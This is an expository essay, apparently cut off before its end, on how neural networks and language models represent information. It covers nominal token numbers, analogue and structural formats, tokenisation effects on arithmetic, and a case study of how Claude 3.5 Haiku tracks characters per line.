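# Formats and Vehicles of Representation in Neural Networks: Nominal, Analogue, Structural and Virtual

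## Vehicle, content and format: the terms and the four kinds

A representation is a state or an object that stands for something else, such as a road sign, a sentence or a map. Cognitive scientists explain perception and decision-making by supposing that the brain forms representations and computes with them. A neural network is a computer program that learns a task by adjusting a large set of numbers, and researchers in artificial intelligence use the word "representation" for what the network acquires in training. In *Intro to the Symposium*, their overview of a special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, Sprevak and Fallon point out that these fields don't agree on what the term means or how to use it.

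The content of a representation is what it is about, or how it represents things as being. The vehicle is the state, event or structure that carries the content, such as ink on paper, a burst of firing in a group of neurons, or a number in a computer's memory. The format is the way a system organises its vehicles, so far as this affects what they represent and how the system can process them.

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, often use the word "features" for both vehicles and contents. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features, which treats features as parts of the network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise dog-related features, which treats them as things in the image. Elhage and colleagues moved between the two senses in 2022. Whether an image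 classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content, separate from the question of whether the vehicle carrying that content is one unit or a pattern across many.

Format is harder to define. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani distinguish formats by the transformations that vehicles can undergo in a system. Klein, in *Transformers and the Format of Thought*, defines format by the operations and guarantees that a representation supports. For instance, a sorted list and an unsorted list can hold the same names, but only the sorted one guarantees that the first name comes earliest in the alphabet. A program that relies on this guarantee can find a name much faster.

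### One temperature, four ways

Suppose that the air in a harbour town is at 20 degrees and that four people report it.

A radio operator reports a temperature of 20 degrees by sending the word "heron", because her code book pairs "heron" with 20 degrees, "anchor" with 21 and "walnut" with 22. The vehicle is the transmitted word. Any other word would have worked as well, and nothing about the three words follows the order of the temperatures, so a listener without the code book cannot work out whether "anchor" means warmer or colder than "heron". This is nominal representation, in which vehicles are assigned arbitrarily and the relations among them mirror nothing in the things represented.

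In analogue representation, some property of the vehicle varies systematically with the quantity represented. In a mercury thermometer, for example, the vehicle is the column of mercury, which grows taller as the air grows warmer. Comparing its height on two days shows which day was warmer.

The third report is a weather map. One mark being to the left of another represents one place being west of another, and the distance on the paper between the town and a cold front represents the distance over the ground. A forecaster who measures the distance on the map can estimate when the front will arrive. The map is a structural representation because relations among vehicles stand for relations among the things they represent. On most accounts, the user or system must also use those relations, as the forecaster does.

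The fourth person has a computer draw a thermometer. The lit column on the screen has a real length. But before anything reaches the screen, the drawing program also handles a column, which it lengthens, shortens and checks against the marks on the scale. The memory holds binary digits that encode a number, and the program's operations treat the number as a height. Nothing in the memory is long or short the way the lit column is. A virtual representation has a vehicle like the program's column, one that exists because other vehicles simulate or implement it.

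All four reports carry the content that the town is at 20 degrees, though the map also carries much more. They differ in what a user can do with them and how easily. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* distinguishes explanations that appeal to the manipulations a system can perform on its representations from explanations that appeal to efficiency. The forecaster's measurement is an example of a manipulation, since no one can measure a gap between code words. Sorting a hundred days by warmth is a matter of efficiency, since it can be done with a code book but is quicker with a row of columns.

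The four kinds are not mutually exclusive. "Nominal", "analogue" and "structural" describe how vehicles relate to what they represent, while "virtual" describes how a vehicle comes to exist. The program's column, for example, is both virtual and analogue.

Thermometers and maps are also public objects made for people to read, and *Frames of Discovery* warns that analogies with such objects can mislead research on cognitive formats. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani even expect cognition to have formats with no counterpart among external representations, and a trained network might well contain one too.

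### Mappings that preserve relations

Talk of one thing "mirroring" another is loose, and mathematics supplies an exact version. Take a set X of vehicles with a relation R among them, and a set Y of things with a relation S among them. A function f assigns to every vehicle in X exactly one item in Y, its content. The function is a homomorphism if it preserves the relation, so that for all vehicles x₁ and x₂:

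if R(x₁, x₂), then S(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

An isomorphism must also pair the members of X and Y one to one, leaving none out, and the condition must hold in both directions: R(x₁, x₂) if and only if S(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

For example, let X contain three mercury columns, a, b and c, which are 10, 20 and 30 millimetres tall, and let Y contain the temperatures 5, 10 and 15 degrees. R is the relation "is no taller than" and S is the relation "is no warmer than".

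| a stands for | b stands for | c stands for | Homomorphism? | Isomorphism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 10° | 15° | yes | yes |
| 5° | 5° | 15° | yes | no |
| 5° | 5° | 5° | yes | no |
| 10° | 5° | 15° | no | no |

The bottom row fails because a stands for 10 degrees and b for 5, but a is no taller than b. If a and b both stand for 5 degrees and c stands for 15, a warmer temperature always has a taller column, but b is taller than a even though they stand for the same temperature. That assignment passes the test with "if" and fails it with "if and only if".

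A mapping that assigns 5 degrees to every column is still a homomorphism, although an instrument that used it would be useless. Preserving a relation in one direction is a weak requirement, and how weak depends on the relation. If R were "is shorter than" and S were "is colder than", both assignments that give two columns the same temperature would fail, because a is shorter than b but 5 degrees is not colder than itself.

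A partial isomorphism doesn't have to include every member of each set. Mercury freezes at about minus 39 degrees, so no mercury column stands for minus 60, and a column in a cracked tube may stand for no temperature at all. Such columns and temperatures can be left out, as long as the rest match one to one and the relation holds both ways.

### The parts of a network

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and current ones use a design called the transformer. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an identifying number. The network uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Embeddings are part of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network runs. The network computes new lists of numbers from the embeddings, layer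 after layer. The list for one position in the text at one layer is an activation vector. If "bank" is a single token, it has one embedding, but its activation vectors in later layers can differ between "river bank" and "savings bank".

A list of n numbers also describes a point in n-dimensional space, and researchers often look for content in the directions of that space. To find how far an activation vector extends along a direction, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. For the vector (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Every unit can contribute to the sum, so a direction can carry a content that no single unit carries. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, examines the idea that models represent high-level concepts in this way. Early formal versions of the idea dealt with concepts that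 have a natural opposite, such as male and female. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and colleagues, extends them to concepts without one, such as whether a text is about an animal.

An attention head is a part of a transformer that compares vectors from different positions in the text and uses the results to determine how much information to bring from one position to another. A recurrent network, an older design, processes one token at a time and compresses the text so far into a single vector, its hidden state.

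Researchers often study such systems with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple model trained to read a variable off a network's activation vectors. In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal state, for example by pushing an activation vector along a direction, and observes the effect on the output. A successful probe shows that information is available in the vectors, but only an intervention can provide evidence about whether the network uses it.

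Good answers alone do not show that a network represents anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that a look-up table, which lists inputs with their outputs, can realise any finite function that a system could compute by processing representations. Some theorists think of neural networks as look-up tables, with the pairs of inputs and outputs encoded in the weights. Two systems can therefore give the same outputs for every input in a finite set even if only one computes with representations, so telling them apart requires examining how they work internally.

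### Mallory's pluralism

The philosopher Fintan Mallory has asked which vehicles and formats we should expect such an inspection to find. In *Formats of representation in large language models* (listed under 2026 in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* on Durham University's *Staff profile*), he defends pluralism about both. In the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he denies that any one component, whether the single neuron, the pattern of activation or the region of activation space, must be the vehicle of representation in a network. One network can contain several systems of representation side by side. Sprevak and Fallon describe the matching claim about format, that a language model need not keep to a single type, whether analogue, structural or symbolic.

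In *Representation in LLMs*, a summary of the paper for a philosophy blog, Mallory first supports this pluralism by comparison. Natural languages have words that refer to objects, sentences that express truth-conditions, and other devices that mark whether a speaker is asserting or asking. The nervous system also appears to have several vehicles and formats. These comparisons make pluralism plausible, but establishing it for a particular network requires evidence from that network's own operations, so Mallory wants the analysis to follow the operations that each architecture implements. In transformers, he finds content in features that the network encodes as directions, and further content in the distances between activations, which attention heads make available to computation.

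He also separates the content stored in a network's weights from the content of its activation vectors. An embedding stays the same across every text the network reads, while an activation vector belongs to one position in one text. A finding about one does not carry over to the other without further argument. For example, a probe that reads a variable off activation vectors does not show where, or whether, the weights store anything about it.

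Mallory counts some representations in a language model as purely nominal, citing certain methods of tokenisation as an example. "Nominal" is narrower than "symbolic", the term Sprevak and Fallon use. Writers on format commonly use "symbolic" for language-like representation, in which parts combine into wholes by rules, but a code word can be arbitrary without combining with anything.

A system has an analogue format, in Mallory's sense, when its structure mirrors some structure in the world. That structure may have many dimensions, unlike the thermometer's single one. Mallory cites the philosopher Nicholas Shea on a practical advantage of this format, which is that a little noise in the vehicle produces only a small error when similar vehicles have similar contents. For example, misreading a mercury column by a millimetre gives a slightly wrong temperature, whereas the error from mishearing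 a code word can be any size.

Mallory holds that structural representation also requires exploitation, meaning that the system's own computations must act on the relations among the vehicles. He explains this by separating medium from format. The medium can vary along some number of dimensions, and the format depends on how many of these the system's operations are sensitive to. A printed bar can vary in height, width and colour, but if its readers attend only to height, adding a fourth kind of variation gives them nothing more to read. By the same reasoning, a network whose activation vectors form an elaborate pattern has no structural representation until some operation responds to the relations in that pattern.

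The paper defines both the analogue and the structural kind by partial isomorphism. Mallory has since accepted an objection from the philosopher Corey Maley and now prefers homomorphism, though he rejects Maley's larger claim that the two kinds are one. He wants to allow redundancy, where a system has two vehicles for the same content. But in the blog post he also writes "if and only if" into the definition of homomorphism, which rules out redundancy for a relation like "is no taller than" among columns of different heights. A one-way condition would allow it. That condition would also allow the instrument on which every column means 5 degrees, so what counts as a structural representation would depend mostly on the demand for exploitation.

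Mallory's summary does not mention virtual representation. The distinction between vehicles and their realizers, the lower-level states that make them up, gives the notion some support. According to *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation*, cognitive psychology picks out vehicles by the causal properties to which cognitive mechanisms are sensitive, and explaining cognition in terms of vehicles can capture generalisations that are not apparent from the realizers. But every vehicle has realizers, including ones that are not virtual. The column in a mercury thermometer is made up of atoms, and no one would call it virtual, because the atoms do not represent anything. The binary digits underlying the drawn column, however, are themselves vehicles, with numbers as their contents.

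### Format and what fixes content

A vehicle's format does not settle what the vehicle represents. The height of a mercury column represents temperature in a thermometer and air pressure in a barometer, even though the vehicles are alike and the format is the same. Philosophers have rival explanations of what determines a vehicle's content, and Goldstein and Levinstein survey several in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Roughly, a state's content depends on what it carries information about (informational accounts), what causes it (causal accounts), what its structure matches (structural accounts), or what it has the function of representing (teleosemantic accounts), where the function may come from evolution or learning.

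Work on language models shows that the two questions can be answered separately. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the internal states of a model trained only on text can be about the world outside language. They hold that these states can, and that this requires referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing in the world to which it refers. In a separate paper, Mallory applies a teleosemantic account to one algorithm that produces word embeddings, and concludes that the embeddings' descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. On that view, the embedding of "lake" concerns the contexts in which the word "lake" appears. One could accept or reject either account of content without changing any claim about how the vectors are organised.

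Complex content does not require a complex format either. Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that transformers support at best a linear format for processing, while human language relies on richer ones. Sprevak and Fallon explain that, on his view, language models can still represent complex structures, including causal structures in the world.

Some philosophers think the case for realism is stronger for vehicles than for content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, discuss a 2025 book in which Frances Egan defends realism about vehicles alongside a pragmatic view of content. Realists argue that a pattern of neural activity is real because researchers can find the same pattern in other systems. But Mace replies in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that no one has settled how to measure whether two patterns are the same. The same problem arises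 for trained networks, since two models that learn the same task can end up with quite different weights and activations.

Format and content are least clearly separated in structural accounts, because the organisation of the vehicles helps determine what they represent. But a structural match is not enough to ground content. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) develops the view that the match can do so only if the system exploits it in performing its task successfully.

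## Token numbers: representation by arbitrary assignment

Mallory's example of nominal representation comes from the tokeniser, the program that turns text into numbered tokens. The usual procedure assigns the numbers in a definite order, so although they look as arbitrary as the radio operator's code words, showing that they work only as labels takes some checking.

### From text to embedding row

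Most language models use a version of byte-pair encoding. As Singh and Strouse explain in *Tokenization counts* (2024), the method starts with single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a body of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

In the text "sea sea seal tea", the letters s, e, a, l and t get the numbers 0 to 4. The most common pair is e followed by a, which occurs four times, so "ea" becomes token 5. The most common pair is now s followed by "ea", which occurs three times, so "sea" becomes token 6. If the procedure stops there, "seal" becomes 6, 3 and "tea" becomes 4, 5.

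The network's embeddings form a table with one row for every token. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a common design in which the vector that enters the first layer at position i is

h(i) = E[xᵢ] + P[i],

where xᵢ is the token number at that position, E[xᵢ] is the embedding row with that number, and P[i] is a row from a second table that depends only on the position. After the last layer, an output table, also with one row per token, produces a score for every token number. The tokeniser then turns the chosen number back into text.

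### Renumbering the vocabulary

Suppose that a network has a vocabulary of four tokens and embedding rows of two numbers each.

| Token | First numbering | Second numbering | Embedding row |
|---|---|---|---|
| sea | 0 | 2 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| lake | 1 | 0 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| is | 2 | 3 | (0.1, 0.7) |
| cold | 3 | 1 | (−0.5, 0.4) |

Under the first numbering, "lake is" becomes 1, 2, and the network looks up (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7). Under the second, it becomes 0, 3. If an engineer has moved the rows to match the new numbers, the network looks up the same two vectors, and every later layer computes what it did before. If "cold" then gets the highest score, that score belongs to number 3 under the first numbering and number 1 under the second, and the tokeniser turns both back into "cold".

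The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. Let π be any permutation of the token numbers, let E and U be the embedding and output tables, and define new tables by E′[π(t)] = E[t] and U′[π(t)] = U[t] for every token t. If the tokenizer is renumbered to match, it outputs π(t) where it used to output t, the look-up returns the same row as before, and π(t) receives the score that t used to receive. The network's function from text to text is unchanged.

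After the renumbering, the network still picks the row with the given number, and only the order of the rows in storage has changed. If it needed new operations for the new numbers, the result would prove little, because a suitable change in the reader can make up for any change in a code. For example, if someone scrambled the heights of mercury columns, a person who judged warmth by height would have to consult a list instead.

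Renumbering the tokens without moving the rows of the embedding table to match would ruin the output, since "lake" would then retrieve the row for "sea" or "cold". The network depends on which number it receives, but it doesn't use the order of the numbers or the distances between them. The similarity between "sea" and "lake" is in their rows, which have similar values however the tokens are numbered.

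### Labels and rules

In *The Organization of Learning* (1990), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel used the term "nominal" for a minimal kind of representation, in which the vehicles serve only to distinguish things. For example, shirt numbers in a football team identify the players, but adding 4 and 7 gives no information about player 11. Richer representations also support operations such as ordering and addition, whose results are true of the things represented. Token numbers are the clearest example of nominal representation in a language model, though the directions that carry features may also be arbitrary.

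In *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, the philosopher Gabriel Greenberg (2022) draws a similar contrast between two rules that connect the same signs with the same contents. He imagines a dial that reports how many gallons of water a tank holds, from 0 to 4. In one system, the number of gallons is the dial's angle divided by 45, so 90 degrees means 2 gallons. In the other, a random process has paired angles with amounts, and 90 degrees happens to mean that the tank is empty, while 0 degrees means 4 gallons.

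The first rule is iconic because a single clause determines every sign's content from its form. The second rule is symbolic. It has a separate clause for each sign, and the sign's content doesn't depend on its form. Someone who has learned the iconic rule from two angles can work out what a third means, but someone using the symbolic rule needs the whole list of signs and their contents. A tokeniser's vocabulary is such a list, with tens of thousands of entries.

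Greenberg applies the distinction at several levels. The names in a seating chart are symbolic, but their arrangement is iconic because it matches the positions of the people in the room. Similarly, each number in a list of token numbers is arbitrary, but the numbers follow the order of the text, and the network uses that order through the position table.

### Does the numbering track frequency?

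*Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) points out that the order of merges is not arbitrary, because the most common pair is always merged first. Singh and Strouse used this order as a proxy for token frequency when they had no access to a model's training data. But the numbers match frequency only loosely. In the four-word text, "ea" got a lower number than "sea", although once "sea" exists, "ea" remains a separate token only in "tea". "Ea" therefore occurs once and "sea" three times, while the letter e, token 1, never occurs on its own.

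According to *Token-Native Storage* (2026), a common token in a real vocabulary can have the number 40,000 and a rare one 400. *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026) measured this mismatch between number and frequency on text from Wikipedia, using an OpenAI vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Numbers below 128 accounted for 13.6% of the tokens in the text under the original numbering and 45.7% after renumbering by frequency. But the comparison provides little evidence about the order of merged tokens, because the lowest numbers in that vocabulary belong to single bytes rather than merged tokens.

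So the numbers carry some information about frequency and, on a strict reading of the definition, are not purely nominal. But the network never uses this information. Renumbering the tokens at random and moving the rows to match would destroy the trend without changing any output.

Other programs do use the order. A tokeniser uses it as a list of steps. *LBPE* (2024) explains that when a tokeniser merges pairs in new text, it gives priority to tokens with earlier ranks. Anyone who renumbers the vocabulary therefore has to keep the old merge list. Some compression programs use fewer bytes for small numbers, so they compress better when common tokens have small numbers. The same numbers can be mere labels for a network and an ordered scale for a compressor, so calling them nominal makes sense only relative to the operations that use them.

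### Where to cut a numeral

Renumbering leaves the tokens themselves alone. Changing where the tokeniser cuts the text can affect performance a great deal, especially in arithmetic.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokeniser cuts longer numerals into threes from the left. Singh and Strouse used commas to force cuts from the right instead. They gave the March 2023 versions of both models 90 addition problems, with numbers of seven to nine digits, after showing eight solved examples. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.6% to 97.8% correct and GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. One of their problems shows what changes:

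| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With cuts from the right, tokens in the same column cover the same powers of ten, but with cuts from the left, the final "36" depends on digits from two different tokens in each number. When the sum was longer than both numbers, as it is here, GPT-3.5's accuracy with cuts from the left fell to 8.25%. The model always got the first three digits right, and its errors nearly always included the fourth, where the second token of the answer begins.

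Dollar signs and hashes worked about as well as commas, so the familiarity of commas in written numbers does not seem to explain the gain. Separators that still grouped the digits from the left did not help. Adding spaces to give the model more tokens to compute with did not help either.

Those models are now old, and the effect was already weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, though it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Designers still divide numbers into tokens in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen models among those with single-digit tokens, and OpenAI's recent open models and newer versions of Llama among those with tokens of up to three digits. It also cites controlled experiments in which models with single-digit tokens did better at arithmetic.

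More recent work confirms that the way a numeral is split into tokens affects a model's output. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) gave the same text to an unmodified model, Granite 4.2 3B, and varied only the tokens of the last numeral. Splitting 1245 into four single digits disrupted the text the model wrote next. Granite was trained on chunks of up to three digits, so the result shows that a model depends on the splits it was trained with, but not which splits are best.

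Such effects arise partly because the way a number is cut into tokens changes the task. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that a model that writes 578 as a single token must finish the whole sum in one pass through the network, whereas a model that writes single digits can leave the later digits to later passes. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small transformers on three-digit addition, varied the tokens of the problem and of the answer separately, and traced most of the effect to the answer. In GPT-3.5, however, Singh and Strouse found that changing the cuts in the answer alone helped less than having the model first repeat the problem with the new cuts. The two experiments compared different ways of cutting, so they do not settle whether the tokens of the problem or of the answer matter more in large models.

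Token numbers remain arbitrary despite these results. If 347 is one token, its token number need not be related to that of 348, so the network has to learn how the two are connected. If 347 is three tokens, each digit still has an arbitrary token number, but the order of the digits follows place value. How a tokeniser splits numbers can also affect what the embedding rows learn to encode. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two tokenisers for six-digit addition. The rows developed a pattern from which a probe could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 when numbers were split into three-digit chunks, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

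### Training with frozen rows

In an ordinary model, the embedding row assigned to an arbitrary token number usually has meaningful structure. *Convergent Evolution* also reports that a probe could read the last digit of the number a token stands for almost perfectly from GPT-2's embedding rows. Training produces this structure, and Andrey Bochkov has tested whether models need it by fixing the rows in advance.

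Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, made each row of the embedding table from an image of the token's written characters. Models with up to half a billion weights learned to predict text with these rows frozen. Tokens that look alike get similar rows, so the rows are not arbitrary. A version with rows made from random noise is a better test of arbitrary labels, and it also learned, though five to ten times more slowly. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, one model with frozen rows scored 22.29% and its trainable counterpart scored 11.37%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so they do not support the claim Bochkov bases on them, that frozen rows improve reasoning.

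A simpler design replaces each row with the token number itself, written as 16 binary digits and repeated to fill the input vector. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) trained three models with these fixed codes and three with a learned table, again with about half a billion weights each. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.36 with the fixed codes and 2.44 with the learned table, but this difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

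The learned table did better in a larger test that Bochkov (2026) describes in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* The models had 1.7 to 1.8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. In PIQA, it picks the better way to do an everyday task, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage.

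| Input | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.79% | 72.69% | 47.72% |
| Binary codes | 52.40% | 70.51% | 42.75% |
| Binary codes, recoded | 51.44% | 71.16% | 42.29% |
| Binary codes, rescaled | 53.34% | 71.49% | 44.52% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | – |

The models with binary codes have fewer weights. Adding a layer to one of them made up most of that difference, but raised its HellaSwag score only to 52.85%.

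With binary codes, the digits of the token number affect the computation. The codes for tokens 6 and 7 differ in one of 16 digits, so the two tokens get similar inputs whatever their strings mean. The renumbering argument fails for this design because a token's number determines its row. Bochkov tried one other assignment, in which each new digit combines at least four of the old ones, and it scored about one point lower on HellaSwag. A single run of each model is not enough evidence that every assignment would do as well.

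The experiments in Bochkov's 2025 paper support the claim that later layers can build useful structure from inputs that have no semantic structure. They don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that meaning is not a property of the embedding table at all. A learned table still helps, and it can contain information about what tokens stand for, as GPT-2's does. The models with binary codes also kept a trainable output table with a row for every token, so token-specific structure could develop there too.

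### Can a mere label represent?

A sceptic might say that a token number represents nothing, because it selects a row of the embedding matrix much as a key opens a lock, without representing it.

A token number can be a representation even though it is assigned arbitrarily, since words are arbitrary too. Greenberg observes that the Latin for "tree" could as well have been "barbor" as "arbor". Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Representation*, requires a symbol to encode information about something else and to enter into operations suited to that information. To refer, it must also be causally connected to the thing it refers to. In the four-word example, the number 6 encodes the fact that the string "sea" occurs at a certain place. Looking up a row is a suitable operation for information about identity, and the text causes the tokeniser to produce the number.

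Gallistel also expects a "functioning homomorphism", a parallel between symbols and the world that the system exploits. Token numbers have a minimal one, in which two tokens have the same number when they are the same string.

Unlike a key, a token number can be wrong. If an engineer loads the wrong vocabulary file, "sea" may get the number of another string. The network's output will then make sense as a response to the text that the numbers represent, which differs from the text that was entered.

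However, the content is thin, because the number 6 stands for the string "sea", and showing that anything in the network is about the sea takes further argument. Philosophers who think that only structural matches can ground content may still prefer to call the number an index. They would have to explain why the code word "heron" can be used to report 20 degrees when it is just as arbitrary. They could answer that "heron" has its content only because people agreed on a code book. Engineers likewise choose the tokeniser, but what the network does with a token number depends on weights learned in training, not on any agreement.

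## Counting characters in a line: analogue representation

Lines in emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum length. To continue such a text correctly, a language model has to start a new line whenever the next word would cross the limit, so it needs to estimate how many characters the current line already contains. Token numbers don't directly help, since nothing about the number 6 indicates that the token it stands for, "sea", has three letters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, represents this count. They found that its activation vectors move along a curve as the line gets longer. Whether this representation is analogue depends partly on the definition of "analogue", which philosophers dispute.

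### Analogue without continuity

Many people use "analogue" to mean continuous. Nelson Goodman gave an exact version of this idea in *Languages of Art* (1968). On his account, analogue representation of numbers is dense, meaning that between any two different marks there could be a third that stands for a number in between. A mercury column is analogue because between any two heights there is another that stands for a temperature in between. Digital representation is differentiated, meaning that one could in theory determine exactly which number a mark represents.

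The philosopher David Lewis, in *Analog and Digital* (1971), objected to Goodman's account because some analogue machines work in steps. Suppose a computer receives the number 137 as a resistance of 137 ohms. Its engineers could set the resistance by sliding a contact along a wire, or with a switch that adds one-ohm resistors one at a time. The switch has a finite number of positions, so Goodman's account classifies it as digital, but the machine is an analogue computer either way.

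Lewis's other example is a device that multiplies. To multiply 3 by 17, its user puts 3 grams of fluid in one container and 17 grams in a second. The first container drains at a constant rate, say a gram per second, so it empties in 3 seconds. During that time, fluid flows from a large tank into a third container, initially empty, at a rate set by the amount in the second, here 17 grams per second. The third container ends up with 51 grams. If the "fluid" consists of one-gram metal pellets, every amount is a whole number, but the device still multiplies by means of amounts.

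Lewis proposed that analogue representation uses physical magnitudes that are basic, or nearly basic, in a good formulation of physics, such as voltage, resistance and mass. A basic magnitude rounded to the nearest unit is still nearly basic, so the switch and the pellets count as analogue. A binary number stored as 36 positive or negative voltages is also a physical magnitude in a loose sense, because one can calculate it from the voltages. But the calculation combines many two-valued quantities, and Lewis takes that to be the mark of digital representation.

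Corey Maley drops the appeal to physics and looks at how the vehicle varies. As Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, defines it, an analogue representation has some property whose amount specifies the amount of the thing represented. Let f(q) be the amount of that property when the quantity has the value q. For a property that increases with the quantity, the conditions come to this:

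if q₁ < q₂, then f(q₁) ≤ f(q₂);

if q₂ − q₁ > r, then f(q₁) < f(q₂).

The number r is the resolution, the size of the differences the representation may miss. For a second hand that ticks once a second, r is one second. Half a second can pass without the hand moving, but if the hand has moved, time has passed. The function here maps the quantity to the vehicle, so many temperatures can share one height. The second condition also excludes a thermometer whose column stays at the same height at every temperature, provided that r is smaller than the range it is supposed to cover.

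The three accounts classify some familiar devices as follows.

| Device | What varies | How | Goodman | Lewis | Maley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury thermometer | height of the column | smoothly | analogue | analogue | analogue |
| Second hand that ticks | angle of the hand | in steps | digital | analogue | analogue |
| Hourglass | amount of sand below | grain by grain | digital | analogue | analogue |
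| Digital thermometer | pattern of digits | in steps | digital | digital | not analogue |

The second hand and the digital thermometer both move in steps, and only Lewis and Maley distinguish them. Maley argues in *Structural and Analog Representation* that a column of 74 centimetres is taller than one of 73, whereas the digits "74" are only a different pattern from "73".

Continuity isn't sufficient for analogue representation either, because a continuous vehicle can carry a nominal representation. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, describes a network whose activation vectors can vary smoothly, but whose later layers respond only to which of ten regions a vector falls in. Movement within a region changes nothing downstream, so the regions function as arbitrary symbols.

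Maley also requires the order to be the one that the magnitudes already have. Suppose that 0, 1 and 2 degrees correspond to heights of 12, 44 and 5 centimetres. The mapping would preserve order under an invented relation that puts 12 before 44 and 44 before 5, but it would not be an analogue representation, because that relation ignores which heights are greater.

### From one dimension to several

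The height of the liquid in a thermometer varies over time as the temperature does. In a black-and-white photograph, the shade of grey varies from point to point rather than over time. Maley treats horizontal and vertical position as independent variables, like time for the thermometer, and the shade of grey as a dependent variable. The photograph preserves the order of both position and brightness, since points further left in the picture stand for points further left in the scene, and lighter greys stand for brighter light.

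Some representations preserve only the order of places. On a floor plan, the position of the "you are here" dot relative to the other marks matters, but its shade doesn't represent anything. Simple representations can also be combined into one with several dimensions. Thermometers spread across a region make a temperature map, and a series of photographs makes a film, with time as a third independent variable. Maley uses this extension to argue that structural representation is simply analogue representation.

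In all of these examples, the representation has several dimensions because the thing represented does. The number of characters in a line, by contrast, is a single quantity, but the vectors that track it vary in several dimensions.

### What the model has to work out

One of the texts that Gurnee and colleagues used has an implied limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs nine characters including the space. That would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because the line would reach only 46 characters.

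The model has to infer the maximum line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet written. To study this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

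### A curve in six dimensions

The researchers first trained a linear probe, which predicts the count from a single direction in the activation vectors. In an early layer, its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the counts (R² = 0.985). The model might store the count as a length along a straight line, but a curve shaped like a coiled spring could produce the same result. A ruler held against the side of a spring measures how far along the coil a point is, even though the wire winds around.

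To see the shape directly, they averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which the averages varied most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. In these six directions, the averages form a winding curve, which looks like a helix in the first three.

They had also broken down the activation vectors into features, which are directions from a large dictionary learned by a separate program. Ten features respond to the count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts two features are active at once. The ranges widen as the counts grow. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Together the ten features closely reproduce the curve, so one can describe the same representation either as a curve or as a set of overlapping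 features.

Training produces a curve because winding through a few dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a straight line, 150 counts would either lie so close together that they are easy to confuse or stretch so far that the vectors for high counts become very long. Transformers also rescale their vectors between steps, which removes much of the difference in length. A separate direction for each count would avoid the crowding but would use 150 dimensions.

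Because the curve is squeezed into six dimensions, the vectors for two distant counts can be more alike than those for two closer ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. It is high for neighbouring counts, drops below zero for counts further apart, and becomes positive again for counts further apart still.

### From the count to the line break

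The count begins with the embeddings, which contain information about the length of each token. Several attention heads in the first layer then estimate the current position in the line. Near the start of a line, these heads attend to the last line break. Further along, they spread their attention over recent tokens. One head, for instance, attends to the break for about four tokens, during which its output favours counts of 5 to 20. Once it no longer attends to the break at all, its output favours a count of about 40, adjusted for unusually long or short tokens.

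Each of these heads contributes a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. Five heads in the first layer give an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers give 0.97.

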